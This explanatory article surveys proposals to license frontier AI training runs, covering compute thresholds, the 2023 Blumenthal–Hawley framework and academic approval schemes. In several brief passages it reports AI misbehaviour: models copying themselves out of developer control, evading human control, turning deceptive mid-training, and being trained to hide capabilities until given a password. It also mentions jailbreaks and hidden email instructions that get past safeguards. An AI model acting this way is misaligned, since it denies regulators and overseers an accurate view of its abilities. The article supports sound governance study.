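# Proposals to license frontier AI training runs before they begin

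## What it means to license a training run

A training licence is government permission that a developer must get before starting a very large AI training run, the long computation that gives a model its abilities. Since 2023 legislators, academics and campaign groups have proposed several designs for such a licence, mainly in the United States. The proposals are aimed at frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Governments already require permission before anyone tests an experimental aircraft, builds a nuclear reactor or sells a new drug. The proposals would give some public body, the licensor, a similar power to grant, refuse or withdraw permission to train, or to attach conditions to it.

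People often confuse licensing a training run, which happens before training begins, with a government check on a finished model before its public release. Many arguments for one policy do not apply to the other.

### From plan to release

Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, described how it built a model with 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. The main steps are common across the industry:

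1. Planning and small test runs. The developer secures chips, collects data and trains small models to find out what works. Meta's engineers trained several small models on each candidate mixture of data and used the results to predict how a large model would do on the same mixture.
2. Pre-training. The model starts out as random numbers. The developer runs it through an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). For the Meta model that meant 15.6 trillion tokens.
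3. Post-training. The developer tunes the model to follow instructions and adds or sharpens particular skills, such as writing code or using software tools. This stage is usually cheaper, but it can change what the model can do by a good deal.
4. Internal use. Staff and hired testers work with the model, and the company may put it to work on its own research.
5. Release. The developer offers the model through a website or a programming interface, or publishes the weights (the trained values of the parameters) for anyone to download.

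A government could step in anywhere along this path. Before pre-training, it could ask for the plan, inspect the data centre's security, or refuse permission, and a training licence applies at this stage. During pre-training, it could require tests of the partly trained model and halt the run if they go badly. After post-training, it could examine the complete model and restrict its use inside the company or forbid its release. After release, it could still fine the developer or order it to shut off access, but it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

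Developers go back to old models and train them further, so a licensor needs a rule for when a new run begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model, and anything the same developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model. They exclude small experiments done before that run.

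### Counting the operations

Proposals commonly pick out the runs they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For the standard kind of language model a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting. To make a prediction, the computer does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Meta's model the sum is

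6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

which matches the figure the Llama Team reported. That is about 120 times the compute behind GPT-3, the model OpenAI announced in 2020, which took 3.1 × 10^23 operations by the count in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

The Meta model, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is well above the European Union's legal threshold but below California's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26. The Meta model also dates from 2024, and any fixed threshold becomes a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities as developers learn to get more out of each operation.

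Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any given token, and the rule of thumb should count only these active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^24 operations. An official who counted all 400 billion parameters would get about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

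A licensor would probably also want to estimate a run's compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. The European Commission gives an example using Nvidia's H100 chip, running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations would keep 20,000 chips busy for about 117 days. A developer has to book that much hardware ahead of time, so it knows roughly how large the run will be before it begins. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, including those made in advance. Compute is one of the few facts about a future model that an outsider can check beforehand, although it is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

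### Notification, registration, licence, review

Governments have several legal tools for dealing with a planned or finished model, and they differ mostly in whether the developer has to wait for an answer.

Notification is the lightest requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer whose model meets the AI Act's test for high-impact capabilities must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting it or learning that the model will. A model whose training compute reaches the 10^25 threshold is presumed to meet the test. Developers can estimate compute from their plans, and the Commission wants them to do so before pre-training starts, so the notice may well arrive before the model exists. The developer can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra safety duties apply, but the developer does not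 need the Commission's consent to train.

Registration puts the developer on an official list and can closely resemble a licence. Under the text on the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* page, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and a required payment. The developer must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Unlike an applicant for a licence, the developer only has to file and pay, and does not have to persuade an official that a particular run is safe.

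Under a training licence, a developer must apply for approval and wait for it before starting a run. If the licensor refuses, the run does not happen. If it agrees, it can attach conditions, such as security requirements or testing during the run. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise a current American example, a bill that would pause advanced development until a federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would then issue the permits.

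Under release review, a developer is free to train a model, and the government decides afterward whether it can be released. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft of this type, under which the government could block a model it judged unsafe.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, points out that a government could adopt a hybrid, requiring a licence only for deployment but making it depend on how the developer had trained the model. A company that wanted to sell its model would then have to follow the training rules from the start, even though it would not need permission to begin. The word "licensing" also does not show which stage a proposal would control. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the broader term "approval regulation" to cover controls on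 training, on the release of weights and on access through a programming interface.

### What the licence attaches to

A licensing scheme must also specify what it licenses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes in passing that a government could license either the activity or the entity. In practice, it could also license the finished model or the hardware.

A regulator can license the developer, as bank regulators license banks. It examines the company's security, staff and internal controls, and a company that passes can do many things under one licence. This is cheap to run and gives the regulator a licence to revoke if the company misbehaves. Its weakness is that a well-run company may still plan a reckless run, and licensing only the company would not alert the regulator to that plan.

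If the licence covers a single run, the licensor sees the plan for that run, including how much compute, what data and which safeguards it will use. The licensor must also make a new decision for each run, which may delay it. Experimental aircraft are a rough precedent, since in the US they need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

A licence for the finished model resembles drug approval. Officials can test the model before approving it, which is a large advantage, but the training is already over. Such a licence is a form of release review, unless the company also needs it before using the model internally.

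The last option is to license the chips or the data centre. Large clusters are physical places with owners, so a regulator can find and inspect them. The regulator can learn from an inspection how much computing a cluster could do, but it would need further information to know what a customer is training there.

These licences can be combined. Smith imagines Microsoft holding a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would then apply for a second licence to train a frontier model in one of them, and a third to offer the model to customers. Each licence would carry its own conditions. This arrangement is appealing when one company owns the hardware and another builds the model, because each answers for the part it controls, but it also requires three applications for one product.

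### Why act before training, and what makes it hard

Reviewing a model at release is simpler than licensing its training, and officials would have better evidence. The case for a training licence therefore has to rest on things that can go wrong before release, or that a decision at release would handle badly. Anderljung and colleagues developed much of that case in 2023.

One worry is theft, since anyone who copies a trained model's files has the model. Smith describes a hypothetical case in which a rival country steals a frontier model from a poorly secured cluster, so a review before release would come too late. In the best-known leak, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. The leak shows how fast a copy can spread, but because Meta was already sharing the weights, it is weak evidence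 of how easily an intruder could steal them from inside a company. The risk of theft alone also supports only a security standard that applies from the start of pre-training. A licence would add a requirement that someone check the security before training begins.

A model can also cause harm before the company releases it, or without ever being released. Testers and employees use models before the public does, and a company may keep a model for its own research indefinitely. California's definition of catastrophic risk, as the National Law Review reports it, includes the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must assess the risk from internal use in their published safety frameworks. The state does not require them to get permission first. European law also covers some internal use. The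 European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that only helps its maker's researchers might fall outside that wording. Regulators could address this gap by requiring a review before internal use, and a supporter of training licences needs to explain why that would not be enough.

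Cost is one reason to decide before training begins. A 2025 California Legislature bill analysis quotes a statement that companies were spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" to train their most advanced models. If officials refuse permission after a developer has spent that much, the developer loses most of the money, so both sides will feel pressure to find a way to say yes. This is a plausible guess about incentives, not a finding. But Mark and Scher describe a similar structure in US nuclear regulation, where a company needs one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it. An early decision can also help the developer, which learns the conditions before it pays for the run.

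The drawback of licensing a training run is that the licensor has to decide before there is a model to test. It can read the plan, inspect the data centre, review the company's past conduct and study the results of the small test runs. It can also ask for a capability forecast, a prediction of what the finished model will be able to do. The European Commission already invites forecasts of benchmark scores from developers who want to show that a model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. A licensor would most want to know about particular abilities, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that these sometimes improve suddenly as compute grows, even though a model's overall error tends to fall smoothly.

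Mark and Scher would have developers make a safety case for release before development starts. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Much of the evidence in this one would have to concern a model that does not yet exist. Smith would reduce this problem by tying licences to tests at regular intervals during training, so that the first approval is provisional and the regulator can reconsider it after examining a partly trained model. That seems clearly better than a single decision at the start, though tests during pre-training will miss capabilities that post-training and better tools add later.

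## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023

Licensing frontier models became a serious topic in Congress on May 16, 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Four months later the two senators published a one-page plan for AI legislation, with a licensing regime as its first item. They did not make clear whether a company would need a licence to train a model or only to release it.

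### The May hearing

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in his opening statement to the hearing that the government consider licensing and testing requirements "for development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana later asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman said he would set up an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and give it the power to revoke licences. He also wanted models to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves out of their developer's control, and independent auditors to check the results.

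Because those tests would come before deployment, much of Altman's scheme concerns release rather than training. He went further when Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Altman opposed the pause and instead emphasized standards a model must pass "before training". He may have meant tests of the model's predecessor or a review of the plan, but no senator asked. He added that OpenAI saw no reason not to train its next model, but that it might later fear creating something dangerous during training itself, which is a reason to license training runs as well as releases.

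Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which systems a law should cover. Altman thought a compute threshold would be easiest to write, though Congress would have to lower it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the class by capability, and gave two impromptu examples: a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and one that could help create new biological agents. He wanted startups, academics and open-source projects to be exempt from licensing, though critics still accused him of seeking protection from competitors. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems, not for models as capable as those of 2023.

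Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, wanted a Cabinet-level AI agency and a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs. Before offering a product to something like 100 million people, a developer would have to make a safety case to outside scientists, arguing that the benefits outweighed the harms. Marcus had signed the pause letter, but he told Hawley that deployment was what should be held back. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted rules for particular uses of AI, enforced mainly by existing regulators. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

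Graham and Peter Welch of Vermont compared AI systems to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. Altman called this "a great analogy". The comparison implies permission before construction, whereas Marcus's comparison with drugs implies approval of a finished product. The senators and witnesses used both without noting the difference.

Hawley was sceptical of the whole idea. He said agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and he preferred to let people sue AI companies. Blumenthal warned that companies would easily outmanoeuvre a new agency if it lacked money and scientific expertise.

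Industry support grew after the hearing. Nine days later, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft wanted the government to license highly capable models and the data centres that train and run them.

### The licensing clause

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington. Its five parts cover licensing, liability for harms, national security, transparency and consumer protection. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, has the full text under the title *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

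The one-paragraph licensing clause would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop advanced general-purpose models, for which the senators gave GPT-4 as an example, or models "used in high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. The first category depends on a model's capabilities and the second on its use. A small face-matching system could fall under the second category even if it took very little compute to train, so this category has little to do with frontier training runs.

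The licence would depend on the developer "maintaining" four programmes: risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance (control over the data a model learns from and handles) and reporting of harmful incidents. Because these are standing arrangements within a company, the clause seems to describe a licence for the developer rather than for a single training run.

The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, this phrase excludes companies that already hold a licence, though that was probably not the intention. The body would work with other enforcers, and the senators, both former state attorneys general, suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general a parallel power to enforce the law. The body would also report on technical developments and on AI's economic effects, including those on jobs.

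The regulator's staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, intended to limit capture and the "revolving door", the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it oversees. These rules appear to address Hawley's objection in May. The framework's liability section also calls for his preferred remedy, private rights of action, which would let people harmed by AI sue.

### Permission to train, or registration?

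Several phrases support reading the clause as requiring a licence to train. Its title refers to a "licensing regime", and it applies to companies "developing" models, which happens before release. The phrase "companies seeking licenses" implies an application that the body could refuse. At the September hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Blumenthal summarised the proposal as a licensing regime for companies "engaged in high-risk AI development".

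Other wording suggests registration, with conditions that matter mostly at release. Companies must "register", but the framework does not explicitly forbid them to train, or even release, a model without a licence. The only condition tied to a particular stage is "pre-deployment" testing. The body would also collect "information about AI models", which is easiest to supply once a model exists. A regulator often cannot tell that a model is "used in high-risk situations" until someone has chosen a use for it.

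Accounts from 2023 described the licensing requirement differently. Quartz (2023) described a regime to determine who could develop high-risk models. The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework* (2023) referred to licences for both training and deployment. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Oversight of AI* (2023), told clients that companies would have to register and "pursue a license", but did not say what they could do while waiting for one.

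At the September 12 hearing, Ossoff asked whether the licence would be to train a model to a certain level of capability, to sell access to it, or to deploy it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy, and compared it to the certificate that Boeing needs before an airline can fly a new plane. For training, he suggested a lighter duty to notify an oversight body, in some cases, when a run begins and ends. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley said whether this was what they had meant.

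On the wording alone, the framework is better read as a licence for companies, with its main checks at release. Congress could have turned it into a training licence by adding one sentence forbidding unlicensed companies to start a covered run. Even then, a licensed company could have started further runs without new approval. A new company would have had more trouble knowing when it had to register. If the duty began when it set out to build a model like GPT-4, it would have had to register before or during its first large run. If the duty depended on the finished model's capabilities, the company might have learned of it only after training.

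### What the framework leaves out

The senators set no threshold, but gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. GPT-4 was an awkward standard because outsiders knew little about how OpenAI had made it. Marcus had complained in May that they did not know what data it was trained on. The standard would also have dated quickly, since by now it would cover many models that are not considered frontier models. Altman had wanted licences for systems well beyond those of 2023, so the senators' example would have covered less capable models than he had proposed.

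In September Ossoff asked whether the law should cover only the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level. Brad Smith called this one of the critical questions but did not choose between the two. He gave the hypothetical example of an academic's open-source model that does only four things well (GPT-4 might do 10,000) but that someone could use to create a dangerous virus. Such a model might not count as "general-purpose" and could need far less compute than a frontier model, so a licence required only for the largest training runs might not cover it.

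The framework also sets no standard for refusing a licence. Its four conditions require a company to have certain programmes but don't address what those programmes find. A developer could test a model thoroughly, get an alarming result and still meet the testing condition as written. Altman's tests, which a model could fail, and Marcus's weighing of benefits against harms would each have given officials grounds to refuse a licence.

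The clause also sets no deadline for a decision and provides no route of appeal. These omissions matter more for a training licence than for a register. A company that has reserved thousands of chips loses money while officials delay, and without a deadline a delay can amount to a refusal. If the body were a federal agency, administrative law would probably let a rejected applicant go to court, but the case could outlast the company's plans for the run.

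Graham had wanted an agency that could revoke licences, and Altman had agreed, but the clause does not mention revocation. It also contains no penalty for working without a licence and no budget, despite Blumenthal's warning in May about underfunded agencies. Much of this is excusable in a one-page plan. Blumenthal said at the September hearing that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the text to invite criticism. Still, the plan did not specify any grounds for refusing a company's application.

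### Support and criticism

In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), Brad Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step". He told the senators that licensing was indispensable in some high-risk cases but could not deal with every harm, and that agencies such as the FDA should keep their own powers and learn to assess AI themselves.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that later drafted its own licensing statutes, gave a fuller defence in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). It argued that AI could pose catastrophic risks within three to ten years and that even leading companies struggled to predict when new abilities would appear, so risk management could not be voluntary. The group read the clause as requiring companies to obtain a licence when developing models like GPT-4.

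It also asked for much of what the framework lacked. It said the law should set specific criteria for which systems need a licence, and the oversight body should adjust them as algorithms improve. Models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection or demand forecasting, should be approved quickly through a short form. For the rest, officials should examine technical safeguards, information security and the model's dangerous abilities, including designing biological weapons and copying itself. Direct evidence of those abilities would be available only once training was under way.

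Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was open to licensing. Its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to "license AI software". In its response to the framework, CSET argued that the government must define safety, responsibility and harm before it can license firms properly. It offered its work with the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI, as a starting point, and said it was also studying market incentives and liability law. A record of past incidents would help a regulator decide what to test for, but it would be less useful for judging a planned model whose main dangers might be new.

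William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, made the sharpest objection to controlling training at the September hearing. He accepted that high-risk uses might need licences, but thought regulating the creation of models would be hard because developers could train them abroad. He said that the parameters of even very large models would fit on a big USB drive, and that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. Nvidia sells the chips used for training, so it had a commercial interest in whether training was regulated. Altman had taken nearly the opposite view in May, when he named the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive processors among the things that could help the United States set international standards.

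Dally's point about the USB drive also counts against his conclusion. If a finished model is that easy to carry away, its use is also hard to control, which is a reason to act while the work still depends on a large data centre. His warning that developers might leave is harder to answer, and it applies to any licence that only one country adopts.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, criticised the plan for not going far enough. He praised the senators for combining several tools, but warned that companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into box-checking. Three of the framework's four licence conditions are internal programmes of roughly this kind, and the fourth is a duty to report. Hartzog wanted lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at all. He also wanted them to ban practices such as emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public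 places, whereas the framework would have licensed facial recognition.

Kennedy doubted that Congress was ready for any of it. He said most senators knew very little about AI and were nowhere near able to write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose". He preferred a small first step, his bill with Senator Brian Schatz to require that consumers be told when a machine had produced what they were seeing and who owned the machine.

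### No licensing bill

Blumenthal told the September hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley produced no licensing bill that year. AGORA's copy of the framework, collected in September 2024, is still labeled an unenacted proposal.

Blumenthal and Hawley also had a narrower bill on liability (Miller, 2023). It would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Their 2025 bill on frontier models proposed government evaluation before release but left out the licence.

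## Academic designs for a training licence

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework left open what a company would have to show before a training run and when officials could refuse a licence. Researchers were already working on both questions. In July 2023 one group argued cautiously for licensing development. A policy report the following year set out a full procedure, modelled mainly on the approval of new aircraft. A third paper describes how a government could introduce licensing in stages, starting with a duty to give notice.

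To compare the designs, suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose language model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, which would take 20,000 chips about four months. The company has trained smaller models before and plans to sell access to this one.

### Surprise, misuse and copying

Anderljung and colleagues were 24 people from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could severely threaten public safety, for instance by letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, or by evading human control. They did not think any model of 2023 had reached that point. But they chose the word "could" because many of the rules they wanted would apply before anyone knew what the model was able to do.

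The academic argument for a training licence starts from the difficulty of predicting what a model will be able to do. As language models grew, some abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, improved quite suddenly. People also keep discovering abilities after release. Telling a model to reason step by step made it better at some problems without further training, and access to a calculator or search engine can have a similar effect. Tests at release can therefore miss a good deal of what a model can do.

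A developer also cannot count on its safeguards. It can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get past the refusals. An AI assistant may follow instructions that attackers have hidden in an email. And the developer will probably not have guarded against a capability it does not know about.

Capabilities also spread. Training the best models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running them cost far less, which meant that many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind seems to have had a language model that outperformed it. A Stanford team spent less than $600 on an imitation of ChatGPT, although later research suggested that such imitations fall short of the original.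 The group warned that these examples of spread were not necessarily typical.

Most of this supports testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards. Of these dangers, only theft clearly calls for action before training, and unexpected capabilities make it more serious. If a company learns what its model can do only after training, it must decide how well to guard the model before it has the test results.

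Anderljung and colleagues would build regulation from three blocks. The first is safety standards, which outside experts, academics and consumer representatives would help to write. The second is visibility into what companies are doing, which officials would get from disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is compliance, with tools ranging from voluntary certification, through an authority that can fine offenders, to a licence. A licence depends on the first two blocks, because officials need safety standards, which barely existed in 2023, and enough information to tell whether an applicant meets them.

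### What a development licence would ask for

The group was surer about licensing release than training. It suggested requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, "and potentially to develop it as well". A development licence would address the risks of a model being stolen or used inside the company. It would also cover a company that never sells its model but sells intellectual property created with it. A regulator that oversees development would also learn about the technology sooner, which should help it keep its rules up to date.

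To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep registers of risks and safety incidents, and carry out a risk assessment before each new training run. The security and register requirements are ongoing, much like the four programmes in the senators' framework, but the risk assessment is specific to each run, which brings the licence closer to permission to train.

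Anderljung and colleagues also listed practices that later standards could require. A developer could use experiments on small models to predict what a large one will do. If the prediction was worrying, the developer could test the model more often during training, or delay the run until it had met certain security milestones. A standard could also limit the jump between generations by capping training compute at a set multiple of that used for the largest model known to be safe. In a survey of 51 experts they cite, 94% agreed that leading labs should assess risks before training, though this doesn't show that the experts would support a legal requirement.

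The group looked to experimental aircraft and the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, as precedents. Most people who hold these materials must register with the US government, follow handling rules, undergo security checks and accept inspections. The comparison fits the concern about theft, because the danger from a pathogen or a model begins when someone possesses it. But a laboratory knows whether it has a pathogen on the government's published list, while an AI developer about to start a training run does not know whether its model will belong on such a list.

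The imagined run would fall inside this scheme, because the group suggested exempting only models trained with fewer than about 10^26 operations, an amount of computing it thought would cost around $100 million or more. The company would have to show its security arrangements and registers and complete a risk assessment. The group took no position on which agency should decide, and it did not say what findings would justify a refusal. It was much more definite about finished models, saying that if a model poses severe risks the developer cannot reliably reduce, the developer should not deploy it and should consider deleting it.

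In *AI Regulation*, Shahar Avin, one of the 24, uses a flowchart to fill in some of the missing steps. The company renting out the chips first checks whether the developer is on a sanctions list. The next step is to sort the planned model by its expected capabilities. The rest of the scheme does not apply to low-risk models, and training a very high-risk model is a serious crime. To train a high-risk model, the developer needs permission from a national regulator or a recognised peer-review process. The developer then assesses the risks, an auditor reviews the assessment, and the regulator gets a report.

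Even then, the imagined company would have to train a "minimal viable model" and hand it to outside evaluators before starting its four-month run. If that model showed unexpected risky behaviour, the company would have to stop, tell the regulator and publish an alert for other developers. Otherwise it could train larger models step by step, with outsiders testing checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model). Avin acknowledges that the scheme does not deal with a model that becomes deceptive between two steps without earlier warning. The flowchart marks the law, the licences and the means of detecting unlicensed runs as not yet started.

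### Doubts about licensing

Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence was justified only for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and lighter rules looked inadequate. They also cautioned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Rules written too early could require methods that soon go out of date, and could slow safety research.

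The group worried that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and that a regulator short of expertise is easier to capture. It also worried that officials who can stop a training run could abuse that power for narrow political ends or to serve an authoritarian regime.

Companies might also move to countries with looser rules. The group's most promising remedy was to regulate the models that people in a country can use, because a company will not want to lose those customers. This works well for a licence to release a model but does little for a licence to train one, because a company could train abroad and would have no customers to lose if it kept the model for its own research.

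The approach assumes that training advanced models will continue to need enormous resources. The group thought that if millions of people could afford this training, governments might do better to regulate how people use models and to defend against dangerous uses.

The group's most damaging admission for a training licence was that there was no rigorous way to tell beforehand whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. Some members therefore wanted to define frontier development by its aim, so that the rules would cover any attempt to exceed the general capabilities of existing models. A regulator could then identify a covered run without first judging how dangerous the result would be, but would still have to make that judgement when deciding whether to allow the run.

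### An approval scheme, gate by gate

The policy report *Certified Safe* (2024) turns the general idea of a training licence into a procedure. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, placed in the Department of Energy as an example, and follows a model from first plans to public use. At several points, called gates, the company cannot continue until the agency approves a document or an action.

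The process starts while the company is still designing the model, when its engineers talk informally with the agency about which features and capabilities they will be able to show are safe. At the first gate, the company reports how much compute it plans to use, including for post-training. The full process applies to runs above 10^26 operations, and the agency can also apply it to a smaller run if the design is new in some important way. The imagined run exceeds the threshold, so the company has to apply for authorization to train.

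For a project of this size the agency would normally set up a board of independent machine-learning experts, senior inspectors and officials. The board judges an application with five parts:

1. A full description of the model, including its architecture, its training data and how the company means to offer it.
2. A timetable for training, with the number of operations it will take.
3. Forecasts of the model's performance at set checkpoints during training, with a margin of error for each and the reasoning behind it.
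4. Safety measures, such as frequent testing, strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast.
5. Evidence that the data centre, and anywhere else the company will keep the model, is secure enough for a model of that value.

The forecasts get the closest scrutiny because they determine how much safety and security the company must provide. A company that overestimates its model's capabilities pays for protection it does not need, while one that underestimates them risks closer scrutiny or a pause in training. This gives the company a reason to forecast honestly, but the penalty for overestimating is more certain. Extra security costs money from the start, whereas a pause will happen only if a checkpoint test detects the capability and the board is willing to leave 20,000 chips idle.

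If the board cannot verify the company's reasoning, the application will probably fail and the run cannot begin. The scheme sets no deadline for the board at this stage and gives the company no way to appeal, two gaps it shares with the senators' framework. Presumably the company would revise its plan and try again.

The authorization is also provisional. When a checkpoint result falls outside the forecast range, the company must revise its later forecasts. If the new forecasts are much higher, it must tighten safety and security. The board could halt the imagined run if, a third of the way through, around day 39, the model already matched the best in the world and was still improving quickly. The board could also halt it if the new forecasts would probably have led it to refuse the original application.

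During training, the agency and the company also prepare for the decision on release. The agency takes the lead on the "certification basis", the list of requirements the finished model must meet, while the company takes the lead on planning experiments to show that the model meets each one. Doing this work during the run saves time, but the company commits its money before it knows exactly what the requirements will be.

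After training, the company carries out the experiments. The agency repeats a sample of them, with full access to the model, and the board decides whether the company can release it. If the model fails an item, the board can ask for more evidence. The company can also change the model, which means repeating many of the tests, or ask to deploy it more narrowly. The board might reject a model as a public chatbot but still approve it for use by trusted employees. The certificate lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal, and the agency can later suspend or revoke it.

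### Lessons from aircraft, drugs and reactors

The scheme borrows most from the Federal Aviation Administration's type certification, the process for approving a new aircraft design. The agency and the manufacturer agree on the requirements and on the tests that will show the plane meets them. The requirements can be very exact. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The agency adds special conditions when a design has unusual features, and it wrote 32 for the Airbus A380.

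*Certified Safe* borrows from drug regulation broad powers of inspection and the idea of charging companies fees to help fund their regulator. It also describes a medicine that a company sold in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The case is a strong argument for testing products before sale but a weaker one for controlling their development, since a toxicity test on the finished medicine would have been enough.

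The author cites nuclear power mainly as a cautionary example of approval rules stifling innovation, but concedes that regulation may not be the only reason for the industry's decline in the United States.

Regulators have much less experience with failures of frontier models than with those of drugs or aircraft, which limits the comparisons. The FDA has about a century of data on the harm that drugs do. Aviation regulators know many of the ways a flight can go wrong, so they can write a rule for each, such as requiring that a flight attendant be able to enter the cockpit in case the pilots pass out. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models, and regulators tend to prepare for disasters no worse than those they have already seen. Even a model that passed every item on a long list might fail because of two problems that nobody had considered together. US rules can limit a commercial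 rocket launch to 0.0001 expected casualties, but the author sees no reliable way to calculate such a number for most of the dangers of AI.

AI tests are also easier to fake than flight tests. A flight test takes place in plain view, but researchers have shown that a developer could train a model to seem less capable until someone enters a password. A regulator might therefore approve a model without seeing what it can do. Aviation companies can deceive regulators too, as Boeing did when it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during the 737 MAX's certification.

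Drug companies and AI companies also have different incentives, though partly in the regulator's favour. Drug companies nearly always recall a dangerous product voluntarily, because keeping it on sale could ruin them, but an AI company might profit from leaving an unsafe model in use. But AI models go out of date within a year or so, and a company that cheats on one approval risks slower and stricter treatment of the next, during which competitors could overtake it.

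### A verdict on feasibility

*Certified Safe* grades twelve practical problems as shallow, deep or blurry. Three are shallow, meaning they look solvable, and five are deep, meaning they need much more work. The other four are blurry because there is too little evidence to tell.

Catching unlicensed training counts as shallow, because few data centres can handle a frontier run and the spending is hard to hide. This grade relies partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required owners of the largest computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a licensor would need another way to get that information.

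Licensing training runs raises several deep problems. Someone could secretly use an unapproved model, which is especially a problem when it happens inside the company. It is also hard to write a complete list of safety requirements and to prove that a model meets them. A fixed compute threshold loses its meaning as algorithms improve, and delays could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

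Licensing the training run may not be the easier half of the scheme, even though writing the requirements and proving that a model meets them are tasks for the release decision. The board would rely on forecasts of the model's capabilities when deciding whether to authorize a run, and the author gives no separate grade to forecasting. If the forecasts are poor, the board will often have to change its decision during training.

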